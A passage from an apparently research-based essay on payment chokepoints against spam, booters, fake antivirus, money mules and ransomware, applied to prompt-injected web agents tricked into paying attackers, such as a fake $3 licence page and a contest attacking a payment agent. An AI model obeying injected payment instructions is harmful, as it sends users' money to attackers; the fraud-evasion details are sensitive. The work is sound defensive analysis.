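To take card payments, a seller needs an account with a bank that accepts liability for the sales. Criminals find such an account much harder to replace than a domain or a Twitter account. The best evidence comes from businesses that sold pills and pirated software through spam, and from services that attack websites for a fee.

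### What spam earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers sent no spam themselves, but used spam already being sent by Storm, a network of hijacked computers that received their instructions through relays. They set up eight relays by infecting their own computers, then changed the links in the instructions passing through, so that anyone who clicked on the spam reached the researchers' copy of Storm's online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a basket, but the checkout button led to an error page.

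Over 26 days, Storm's machines tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails with these links. About 82.7 million reached a mail server. The site had 10,522 visits, and 28 of them ended at the checkout button, or one for every 12.4 million attempted emails. Kanich and colleagues counted these as sales, although they couldn't tell whether the visitors would have paid.

The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. A spammer working on commission would have received about half of that. The going rate for sending a million emails was just under $80, about 20 times the spammer's share. A spammer who paid that rate would have lost money, because pvq in the profit equation was far below c. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, at little cost beyond the wages of two or three programmers. Even then, they thought the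 margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt the business.

These estimates are rough. The relays handled only about 1.5% of Storm's machines, and a count as low as 28 could have been 20 or 40 by chance. The researchers also warned others not to apply their conversion rate elsewhere. It would be a poor guide to web agents anyway, because one visitor in 376 tried to buy from the pharmacy, while 4 of the 26 models that Zscaler tested paid for the fake licence.

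### The five parties to a card payment

Spammers' customers mostly paid by card. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites a large online pharmacy that received over 95% of its revenue this way. The paper lists five parties to a card payment: the cardholder, the issuing bank that supplied the card, the card network (such as Visa), the acquiring bank and the merchant. The acquiring bank accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf and is liable for them.

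When a cardholder buys something, the merchant sends the card details and the price to the acquiring bank. That bank asks the issuing bank for authorisation through the card network, and the issuing bank sets the money aside. The two banks settle the payment later, often after about a day, and the money moves then. If the merchant never completes the sale, the cardholder can eventually spend the money again.

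A cardholder who feels cheated can dispute a payment many months after it settles. If the dispute succeeds, the issuing bank reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. The acquiring bank normally recovers the money from the merchant, but it bears the loss if the merchant has disappeared. Banks therefore treat some businesses, including online pharmacies, as high-risk, and many refuse them. Payment companies that accept them may charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. They also commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days.

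A merchant with sales of $1 million a month has $300,000 to $600,000 in this holdback, and can lose all of it if someone complains of a crime. But the holdback is never more than a tenth of the merchant's total sales to date. A seller with good margins could survive losing it, so the time spent unable to take cards may do more damage.

Smaller sellers often sign up with a payment company that processes many merchants' sales through its own acquiring bank, instead of having an acquiring bank themselves. The attacker behind the fake licence page presumably did this to get a Stripe link.

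### Why a bank is harder to replace than a domain

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that sellers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and linked the sites selling pills, replica luxury goods or pirated software to 45 affiliate programmes. An affiliate programme runs the shop, takes the payment and supplies the goods, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission of 30–50%.

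To identify the banks, the researchers attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, of which 76 were authorised and 56 settled. Their card issuer gave them the transaction records, which identified the acquiring bank each time. They found only 13 acquiring banks, and three of these handled the payments for over 95% of the spam.

That figure is a share of emails, not of sales. It also depends on the assumption that all of a programme's sites used the same bank, which was true of the researchers' own purchases with two small exceptions.

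| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | How a seller could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A domain | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Another registrar, for under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind over 80% of the spam | Thousands of other hosts, from about $30 a month |
| An acquiring bank | Three banks served over 95% of the spam | At least five days through a middleman, and up to several weeks directly |

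Domains and hosting were also fairly concentrated, but this helped defenders little because sellers could quickly replace them. McCoy and colleagues estimate that replacing a domain takes minutes and a few dollars. A seller who loses a bank may spend weeks finding a new one and forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars in holdback. This makes the bank a chokepoint, a resource that many attackers share and cannot quickly replace.

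Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four months after the main study. Many programmes changed banks during that time, but only one bank appeared that the researchers had not already seen.

"Click Trajectories" proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain kinds of online payment to acquiring banks on a blacklist. A modest number of test purchases would keep the list up to date, and defenders could add a bank to it faster than sellers could find a new one. American issuers had already blocked some gambling payments similarly.

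Closing merchant accounts might not work as well against injections. Spammers had a short list of banks to choose from because few banks knowingly accept high-risk sellers. A pharmacy that sells Viagra without a prescription is easy to recognise as high-risk, but the seller of a fake $3 developer licence looks like any small software company. Until payment companies learn to recognise such sellers, an attacker may have hundreds of these companies to choose from.

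### Closing accounts one by one

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years, 25 selling pills and 15 selling pirated software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. While they were doing this, owners of well-known brands began using a new complaints procedure:

1. An investigator buys something from the site, and the payment record reveals the merchant account.
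2. The brand's owner sends this evidence to the card network.
3. The card network finds the acquiring bank and tells it to act, with fines if it does not.
4. The bank closes the account.

The purchase costs the investigator a few tens of dollars. In nearly all cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The researchers had data on about 170 complaints. They looked at 233 merchant accounts that had stopped appearing in their purchases, and recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme.

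| Next purchase | Pills, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pills, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded again | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints caused sellers of both kinds to lose their banks. They also seemed to end sales more often, but only for software, and the 38% represents just six accounts. Some programmes had also learned to recognise the researchers' orders, so a failed purchase did not always mean that the programme had lost its bank.

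The stronger evidence for a collapse in software sales comes from the sellers. In November 2011, a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold its products, and it complained again whenever one opened a new account. One programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. Part of this may have been bad luck, because an unrelated banking crisis that month affected one of the four banks these programmes had relied on.

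Pharmacies also suffered. One of their affiliates said that "Visa is burning us with napalm". But pharmacies faced less thorough complaints and had a larger, more profitable business, and most found another bank.

Suppose that opening a new account takes three weeks and that the seller forfeits a 10% holdback each time. If accounts last 90 days, the seller keeps 73% of the revenue that uninterrupted sales would have brought. The share falls to 53% if they last 30 days, and to less than a quarter if they last a week. Sellers can therefore absorb an occasional closure, but weekly closures would ruin most of them, which may explain why persistence in closing accounts matters so much.

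Sellers can protect themselves by opening spare accounts in advance. One pharmacy programme, 33Drugs, took payments through four banks over the same few months. Spare accounts take money and time to maintain, but they let sales continue when one bank stops handling the seller's payments.

The data end in mid-2012, about eight months after the software campaign began, so they don't show whether the sellers later returned. McCoy and colleagues also measured whether sellers could take cards, not whether people received less spam.

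### Fake antivirus and the chargeback limit

Fake antivirus programs warn of infections that do not exist, then sell a licence that makes the warnings stop. The fake licence page similarly invents a problem and charges an agent for the solution. For *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software*, Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues (2011) obtained the records of three fake antivirus businesses from the companies that hosted their servers. Together, the businesses had taken in more than $130 million, mostly in payments of $50 to $100.

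Payment companies drop merchants that receive too many chargebacks, so the sellers took care to stay below the limit. They gave refunds to customers who insisted, because a customer with a refund has no reason to ask the bank for a chargeback. In March 2009, the largest business had its main merchant account frozen for about a month because of its chargebacks. Afterwards it gave more refunds, and its chargebacks fell.

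The same pattern appears in the daily figures for all three businesses. After allowing for recent sales, 100 extra chargebacks in a day were associated with between 64 and 123 extra refunds. Stone-Gross and colleagues suggest that payment companies could use this pattern to find fraudulent sellers, but they had no data from honest businesses to compare it with.

The limit on chargebacks got some victims their money back. The largest business returned about $13.2 million in refunds and chargebacks, or 11% of its $117 million in sales. This cuts q in the profit equation by about a tenth, far too little to make such a business unprofitable. Fewer than 10% of victims asked for a refund, and the share would probably be lower for a $3 charge.

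The sellers also spread their sales over many accounts. Some payment companies helped by rotating a seller's transactions through several accounts, switching accounts every 30 to 45 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Follow the Money* gives the example of a seller with 50 accounts, none of which would attract much attention. Payment companies can earn close to 15% of each high-risk sale for as long as the fraud lasts, which gives them a reason to ignore it. One payment company advised a fake antivirus business on how to sell more.

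Cutting off the payments altogether may have had a much larger effect. According to eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments* (2011), the security company Enigma Software saw new incidents in its own support records fall by 60% in the two months after police raids in June 2011. The raids may also have frightened sellers who could still take cards, so the loss of payments may not explain the whole fall.

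### PayPal and DDoS-for-hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks by subscription, usually for $10 to $300 a month. Their customers, like spammers' customers, buy willingly, and the attacks harm other people.

Booters are too small to have their own card accounts. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, put the cost of a dedicated high-risk account at $25,000 to $50,000, including the money needed up front. One booter, Asylum, took in about $35,000 over 18 months, more than 99% of it through PayPal. The seller of the $3 licence would earn $2,450 from 10,000 page loads, which is also too little for a dedicated account, and would depend on a company like PayPal or Stripe.

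In 2014, Karami and colleagues wrote software that visited booters' payment pages every day and recorded which PayPal account would receive the money, without having to complete a purchase. They watched 23 booters for about six weeks, then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which froze them and looked for others linked to the same sites.

| | Before | During the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
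| Booters able to take PayPal on a given day | 70–80% | About 50% within two days, then a low of about 10%, then 10–30% |
| Average life of a PayPal account | 7.8 days | 3.1 days |

Seven of the 23 booters closed. These figures probably exaggerate the effect slightly, because the researchers had chosen booters whose PayPal payments worked at least half the time beforehand, and some would have had payment problems anyway. Karami and colleagues said seven weeks was too short to tell whether the effect would last.

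Leaked records from vDOS, a larger booter, cover a longer period. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) found that vDOS had earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. According to PYMNTS, its income peaked at over $42,000 a month in mid-2015, and the action against its PayPal accounts halved its profits. Attacks fell from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000, according to the researchers' figures quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2017). The researchers describe this 40% fall as correlated with the PayPal action, and their attack data are incomplete.

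It is still some of the best evidence that payment measures can protect victims as well as reduce criminals' income. But the measures did not close vDOS. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, recounts that the service kept selling attacks until 2016, when someone hacked it and the authorities arrested its operators.

The short lives of the PayPal accounts suggest that payment companies could deal with small attackers by holding new sellers' money. At 50 page loads a day, the licence seller takes $22.50 a day, so an account that lasts three days collects about $68. A seller who can withdraw this immediately can continue the attack from a new account, but if the company holds the money for a week, the seller gets nothing from an account that closes on the third day. The hold only works if the company finds the fraud before it pays out, and it can't rely on complaints for this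 because they may take months.

### How sellers adapted

Many sellers tried to keep investigators from buying. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers before processing an order, and a few asked for a photo ID or a prescription. Others rejected cards whose first digits matched those of cards used in earlier test purchases, so McCoy and colleagues had to get cards from several issuers. Some programmes sold only to existing customers.

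These checks also drove real customers away. One pharmacy affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders went through after the programme began asking for photo ID. A web page that targets agents would have the same difficulty, since most agents can't answer a telephone or scan a driving licence. Its owner would have to rely on checks that require no action from the buyer, such as blocking certain cards, so investigators would need a variety of cards and addresses.

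Two programmes that sold software stopped the complaints by removing the complaining company's products, and both kept their banks. Only a brand's owner could complain that a site was infringing its trademark, so they could go on selling everyone else's products. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, also to avoid trademark complaints. In the fake licence case, the attacker invented the software package, so there is no brand owner to complain. Card networks would have to enforce their general rules against fraud, or let AI companies submit evidence.

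Sellers also disguised what they were selling. Every card payment carries a code for the merchant's type of business. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacy payments McCoy and colleagues recorded had the correct code. Visa then set stricter rules for the pharmacy codes, and by the last two months of the study nearly 70% of the payments had a wrong code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Banks often close such accounts as soon as they find out, and anyone can report them. But a blacklist based on type of business, like the one Levchenko and colleagues proposed, would miss these payments.

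Many sellers who couldn't take cards or PayPal turned to cryptocurrency, and most of them lost customers. McCoy and colleagues report that software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reports that more than half a dozen booters switched to Bitcoin after PayPal's action and lost much of their business. Lizard Stresser, a booter that took only Bitcoin, turned fewer than 2% of its registered users into paying customers, compared with 15% for Asylum and 23% for another booter that accepted PayPal. Publicity had brought Lizard Stresser many curious visitors, which explains part of the gap. But 42 of its 225 support requests came from people who wanted to pay with PayPal.

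Booters that lost PayPal lost customers because buying Bitcoin was a nuisance and other booters still took PayPal. This may not apply to hijacked agents, which don't compare sellers or give up because a payment method is unfamiliar. If an agent has a cryptocurrency wallet, closing the attacker's card accounts would mostly push the attacker towards payments that nobody can reverse. The evidence from spam and booters therefore supports closing accounts mainly where few agents can pay in other ways.

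### Lawful sellers who lose their accounts

PayPal froze the booters' accounts first and investigated afterwards. Freezing first keeps criminals from withdrawing the money, but a false alarm can leave an honest seller without access to its income. Neither McCoy and colleagues nor Karami and colleagues counted how often this happened.

Honest merchants could often lose their accounts by mistake, because they vastly outnumber criminals. Suppose that 1,000 merchants in a million take money from hijacked agents, and that an automated check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The check would flag 900 criminals and 9,990 honest merchants. Making a test purchase from each flagged merchant would cost much less than mistakenly closing thousands of accounts. The brand owners already did this, basing each complaint on a purchase from the site in question.

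When an injection is involved, even a test purchase shows only which account receives the money, not who wrote the injected text. Someone could plant instructions on a public page telling agents to buy from a competitor, then report the competitor. An investigator looking at Unit 42's page, which told agents to buy $45 running shoes, could not tell whether the shoe seller had written it. Before closing an account, a payment company would need evidence that the account's owner controls the page, or a pattern of such pages that all lead to the same account.

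Chargebacks could also become a less reliable sign of fraud as more people shop through agents. If an agent buys the wrong size of shoe, the customer may dispute the charge even though nobody hijacked the agent and the shop did nothing wrong. Shops that are popular with agents could then reach the chargeback limit because of the agents' mistakes.

Acting against a whole payment company or type of business affects even more lawful sellers. All three fake antivirus businesses used ChronoPay, a payment company whose other clients included Kaspersky, Greenpeace and UNICEF. Cutting it off would have interrupted charity donations as well as the fraud, and Stone-Gross and colleagues suggest that card companies may have hesitated for this reason. In 2011, Visa introduced stricter rules that required banks to have $100 million in equity before they could take on new high-risk merchants online. This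 would have left lawful online pharmacies with fewer banks to choose from.

Delaying payouts does much less harm than closing accounts. A new shop that has to wait a week for its first takings may need to borrow, but it can keep trading while the payment company checks it. The delay could also shrink as the shop builds a record of sales without complaints. An attacker would have to build the same record before each theft, and would lose it whenever an account closed.

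## Bank transfers, money mules and ransomware: when the victim sends the money

Unlike a card payment, which the seller starts, a push payment starts when the payer, or software acting for the payer, tells a bank or a cryptocurrency network to send money to an account. The money is usually hard to get back.

Theft through a hijacked agent resembles a fraudulent bank transfer more than a purchase from a spammer, even when the agent pays by card. The spammers' customers wanted the pills, but the agent's user wanted nothing from the attacker, so no missing parcel will alert them to the theft. The instruction to pay also looks genuine because it comes from the user's own side. A pharmacy that lost its bank also lost sales until it found another, whereas a thief who forwards the money at once loses only what is still in the account when someone freezes it.

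### Money mules and stolen passwords

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that a bank password is worth much less than it seems. American rules limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without trace, any customer could move their savings to a second account of their own, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not afford to guarantee refunds if this were possible, so Florêncio and Herley concluded that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

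The thief therefore needs a money mule, a person whose account receives stolen funds and who forwards them. Many mules think they have a work-from-home job with a foreign company. The thief sends the mule a transfer that the bank can reverse. The mule then sends the money on through a service such as Western Union, in person and with a signature, and the bank can't reverse that. Here is their example of a $9,000 theft in which the mule keeps a 10% commission:

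| | Before the theft is discovered | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule. If the mule has no money, one of the banks is left with the debt.

Mules are much scarcer than passwords. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Brian Krebs, a journalist who had interviewed over 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer, so the thieves would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use all the passwords. Florêncio and Herley compared the passwords to a large lake drained by a narrow pipe. Preventing some password thefts might therefore not reduce the amount of money stolen at all.

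If they are right, the same could be true of hijackings. Suppose an attacker hijacks 10,000 agents a month but has enough mule accounts for only 500 transfers. Hardening the model to prevent 90% of hijackings would still leave 1,000, twice as many as the attacker can use. Closing half the mule accounts would halve the attacker's income. The profit equation leaves out this limit because it treats q, the share of the money left after cash-out, as the same at any volume.

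### Evidence for and against the mule argument

In evidence from the same period, Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American organisations in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen. Krebs had reported these cases, so they may not be typical.

More recent British figures also fit the argument. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals took £104.4 million in 2025 by breaking into people's online, mobile and telephone banking, and £576.4 million by tricking people into sending the money themselves (authorised push payment fraud). If a stolen password were an easy way to empty an account, criminals would have less reason to spend weeks persuading its owner. However, banks check more than a password when someone logs in, which may explain much of the gap.

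The argument, however, covers only American consumers. In *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff (2012) relays Krebs's objection that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which were liable for their own losses. Florêncio and Herley had acknowledged that businesses were better targets, but thought there were too few to account for the huge losses others claimed.

The low asking prices for stolen credentials are only weak evidence that cashing out is difficult. Florêncio and Herley themselves warned that nobody had published evidence of a completed sale.

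Mules have not been scarce enough to keep fraud small in Britain either. UK Finance counted 519,433 payments in authorised fraud cases in 2025, and 12,438 mules whose activity the industry disrupted, or one for every 42 payments. Some of the money went abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, but criminals evidently found accounts to receive the rest. They may use each account more than once. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP fraud performance report* (2023) notes that newer and smaller firms typically receive a disproportionate share of the fraud, which suggests that mule accounts are easier to get at some firms than at others.

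Cryptocurrency is a bigger problem for the argument. Anyone can create a wallet without showing identification, and transfers to it are irreversible, so the thief doesn't need a mule to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. The attacker behind the fake $3 licence page could receive ether directly and would need help only to convert it into ordinary money.

Small payments are harder to judge. Florêncio and Herley considered a thief who takes $10,000 from one account in a thousand transfers of $10. The thief has an even chance of finishing unnoticed only if each transfer has less than a 0.07% chance of being detected. An injection takes $3 once from each of many people, so no single victim sees a pattern, but the pattern is visible in the account that receives the money. If one complaint were enough to freeze that account, the same calculation would apply, and the attacker would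 need fewer than one victim in 1,400 to complain. In practice, a bank may ignore the first few complaints about $3.

### What Britain did about authorised fraud

British banks send most customer transfers through Faster Payments, which moves money almost instantly. Britain has tried three main measures against fraudsters who trick people into sending money through it.

| Measure | Start | How it works | Estimated effect |
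|---|---|---|---|
| Payee-name check | 2020, at the largest banks | The bank compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account, and warns of a mismatch | Relevant scams down 10% by value and 35% by number, relative to firms without the check |
| Compulsory reimbursement | 7 October 2024 | The sending and receiving firms refund most victims and split the cost equally | Scams down 21% by value from 2023 |
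| Payment delay | 30 October 2024 | The payer's bank may hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer | No separate estimate |

The estimate for name checks comes from the Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022), which compared banks that had to introduce the check with firms that had not. This comparison exaggerates the benefit if scams moved from the first group to the second, because each scam that moves lowers one figure and raises the other. Some scams probably did move, since the regulator's earlier paper, *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), found that scams sent to participating firms had fallen while those sent to other firms had risen. In 2021 the firms without checks handled less than 10% of Faster Payments transactions but received 20–30% of the relevant scams by value. The checks now cover more than 99% of Faster Payments, which closes most of that gap in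 coverage.

Criminals also learned to get past the warning. They told victims to ignore it, or claimed that a new "safe" account would not match yet. Some used mule accounts with matching names.

A name check can only catch a fraudster who pretends to be someone else. UK Finance distinguishes two types of scam. In the first, the fraudster redirects a payment meant for a genuine payee, for example by changing the bank details on an invoice. In the second, the money reaches the payee the victim intended, but that payee is dishonest. Redirection fell from over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Losses to dishonest payees rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

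The owner of the fake licence page is a dishonest payee who can publish the exact name on the account, so the agent will get a match. A name check would be more useful against an injection that changes the bank details on a real supplier's invoice, as long as the agent takes the supplier's name from the user's records and stops when the bank reports a mismatch.

### Making banks pay

Under the 2024 rule, firms must refund eligible consumers, small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim, less an optional charge of up to £100. Reimbursement does not depend on recognising the payee. The receiving firm pays half of the refund. Before the rule, a firm usually lost nothing when mule accounts it held received stolen money.

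Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, estimates that the value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023. The number of scam payments fell by less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of low-value scams.

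The evaluation has no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the most fraud improved the most. The rate fell by 52–94% at the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their transactions. The largest fall among the five that had received the least was 23%, and some had no fall. This is what we would expect if liability made firms act against mule accounts, but extreme figures also tend to move towards the average on their own, which probably explains some of the difference. On the sending side, changes at the five firms with the lowest rates ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

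Interviews strengthen the case. One firm said its new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and it then added machine-learning models and the ability to hold risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already refunded most victims under an older voluntary code described smaller changes.

The effect of the delay power is almost impossible to separate from that of the reimbursement rule. The power came into force only 23 days after the rule, so the 21% fall includes any effect it had. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) notes that the law allows firms to delay payments but doesn't require it. A bank that must refund the customer has a reason to use the power, so the two measures may work better together than either would alone. Part of the fall could also come from name checks, which expanded in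 October 2023 and October 2024, although the largest banks had used them since 2020.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses to scams paid into foreign accounts, which the rule excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. In the worst case, the rule caused the entire increase, which would offset more than half of the £73 million saving, but part of the increase might have happened anyway. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but the evaluation's total already includes many of these, and they had been growing since early 2023.

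### Refunds are not recoveries

By March 2026, victims had received £316 million under the rule, or 88% of the money lost in reimbursable scams, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The 88% leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics included those claims and found that firms refunded 65% of losses, up from 54% before the rule.

Sending firms recovered from criminals only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and the industry paid most of the rest. A thief who gets a payment through a British bank therefore keeps about as much as before. Refunds discourage thieves only if their cost makes banks stop more payments. The American thefts that Florêncio and Herley listed had a much higher reversal rate, which may be due to slower transfers as well as to how the cases were chosen.

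UK Finance reported that authorised fraud losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, of which victims got back £354.3 million in refunds and recoveries combined. These totals seem to contradict the evaluation, but the two count scams differently. UK Finance records a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics records it when the payment happens. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 must be for payments made before the rule. UK Finance also includes foreign payments and businesses of every size. Frontier Economics found that the two sets of figures broadly agree when it counts claims by the date they were made and leaves out investment scams.

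Reporting delays explain purchase scams less well. In these scams the victim pays for goods that never arrive, and most buyers notice fairly soon. Purchase scams are the closest British equivalent of the fake licence. Losses rose by 20% to £118.1 million, the highest on record, and the average loss per case was £671. Sellers often persuade the buyer to pay by bank transfer instead of through the marketplace's protected payment system, and an injection could be used to persuade an agent to do the same.

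### Ransomware: payments that no bank can reverse

Ransomware attackers lock or steal an organisation's files and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency, to restore them or keep them private. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, a fall of 35%. Coveware, which negotiates with attackers for victims, reported that the share of its cases ending in payment fell from 85% in early 2019 to 25% in late 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's clients may not be typical, and Chainalysis often revises its totals as it identifies more of the attackers' wallets.

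Ransomware attacks did not fall when payments did. Gangs named more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year, although they sometimes invent or exaggerate these claims.

Victims had been growing less willing to pay since 2019. Better backups may explain this slow decline, as may the realisation that criminals can't be relied on to delete stolen files as promised. Two events in early 2024 might explain a sudden drop in payments that year, but not the earlier decline. In February police took over the systems of LockBit, then the most active gang. A month later ALPHV, another large gang, closed after taking a $22 million payment linked to the attack on Change Healthcare and cheating the partner who had carried out the attack.

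Unlike a ransomware victim, the user of a hijacked agent gets no chance to refuse to pay, so most of the decline in ransom payments may have little relevance to web agents. The measures aimed at the money itself are more relevant.

Sanctions make it illegal to pay a named group. After the US Treasury sanctioned the gang Evil Corp in 2019, hackers linked to it began using other ransomware brands, including LockBit's, which made it harder for victims to know whom they were paying. Investigators can seize a ransom and return it if they get access to the wallet, but few victims recover their money this way. Investigators recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021 because the FBI had the key to the wallet that held them.

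Issuers of stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can usually freeze them. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so defenders can stop a thief mainly when the thief exchanges them. If an agent could pay only in stablecoins, defenders would have one more chance to stop the thief, but they would have to act before the thief swapped the tokens for something else.

Governments have also tried banning ransom payments. North Carolina and Florida prohibit public bodies from paying, and in July 2025 the UK government said it would do the same for the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure. Private companies outside these bans can still pay, so gangs can target them instead. The bans also require a hospital to accept days of disruption for the sake of future victims. A ban on agents paying unknown wallets is much easier to defend, because a user loses almost nothing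 when an agent refuses to buy a $3 licence.

### When a laundering service closes

Ransomware gangs and other thieves use mixers, which pool many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and exchanges that run few checks on their customers. The United States sanctioned the mixer Blender in May 2022. A similar service called Sinbad appeared that October, and the analysis company Elliptic concluded that Blender's operators probably ran it. Authorities seized Sinbad's website in November 2023.

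Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, kept operating for almost three years under American sanctions. In March 2025 an international police operation seized its websites, and Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets. Garantex stopped trading, but within weeks many of its customers had moved to a new exchange, Grinex, which the United States sanctioned that August.

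Garantex kept running under sanctions alone. The seizure and freeze stopped it and cost somebody money, but a replacement was soon available. Such closures resemble the shutdowns of DDoS-for-hire services' short-lived PayPal accounts more than a permanent loss of card payments. They can reduce q through frozen balances, higher fees and delay, but only while defenders keep finding the replacements.

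### What makes a payment system defensible

The British recovery rate gives a rough idea of how much banks now take back from an attacker. If they recover 16% of the money and a mule keeps 10% of the rest, q is about 0.76, close to the 0.8 assumed for the $3 licence. The seller would break even at about 624 page loads instead of 577. To lower q to 0.2, at which the attack loses money at any volume, banks would have to stop or recover about 78% of the payments by value.

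That is possible. UK Finance reports that banks prevented 70% of attempted unauthorised remote banking fraud in 2025. But banks concentrate on transfers that look unusual, and a $3 payment to a software seller does not. The receiving bank would probably have to look for many small payments arriving in one account.

Time matters most, because a freeze only works on money that has not yet moved. Holding a new seller's card takings for a week leaves time to find the fraud, but a mule can empty an account within minutes of a Faster Payment arriving. Delaying every transfer would be a nuisance, but delaying only first payments to new accounts would affect far fewer people.

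Someone must also be able to stop the money and have a reason to do so. British firms that received stolen money had been able to stop it for years, and those with the worst records improved the most after they became liable for half the loss. No one in a cryptocurrency network has both the power and a reason to stop a payment, though the exchange where the thief cashes out might, if it obeys the law.

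The other requirement is that criminals can't easily switch to payments the measures don't cover. Name checks worked less well while some firms didn't offer them, and the reimbursement rule doesn't cover international payments. For web agents, an attacker's alternatives depend on how each agent can pay. Economic measures have a good chance of working when an agent pays by domestic bank transfer to an identified account, with a delay for new payees and liability for both banks, but only if the same agent can't also send ether to any address on a web page.

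## Payment controls built for agents

Before an agent opens any page, whoever sets it up can decide whom it may pay and how much. Spending caps, lists of approved payees and signed purchase instructions all work on the payer's side. In the profit equation, a cap lowers v, the amount taken each time, while payee lists and signed instructions lower p, the chance that a page load ends in a payment. Action against the recipient's account lowers q, the share that the attacker keeps, but a bank can freeze that account only after finding it.

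Closing the account behind the fake $3 licence would protect every agent that might have paid into it. A payee list directly protects only the agents that have one, but if enough agents do, the attack becomes unprofitable, which benefits the rest too. In the earlier example, the seller keeps $2.40 of each payment and spends 10 cents on each page load, so the attack loses money once p falls below about 4.2%. Since p starts at 15%, the page would become unprofitable if lists blocked the payment for just over 72% of visiting agents. An attacker who gets page loads for free could still, with enough loads, profit from the other agents.

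### A fixed check between the model and the money

A developer can place a program between the model and its payment tool to check each payment against a written policy and refuse any that break it. The program contains no language model, so injected text cannot make it ignore the policy. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured the effect of such a check.

The attacks came from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, and contestants wrote nearly all of them in one week of March 2026. They chatted with a payment agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it send money to someone outside its policy. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with and without the check. At three of the contest's five levels, the policy limited the agent to between one and three approved recipients and capped each payment at $500 to $2,500. These levels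 test the check best:

| | Model alone | Behind the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a recipient not on the list | 140 | 0 |

Models attempted a payment in about 37% of runs in both conditions, and most of these payments went through, so the check did not reach zero by blocking everything. The check refused 187 of 25,640 transfers, 148 because of the recipient and the rest because of an invalid amount, a broken limit or a missing code.

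If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. One contestant's attacks tend to resemble each other, so Uchibeke used the 790 contest sessions as the trials instead of the individual runs. By this estimate, an attack could still get through in up to 3/790 of sessions, or 0.38%.

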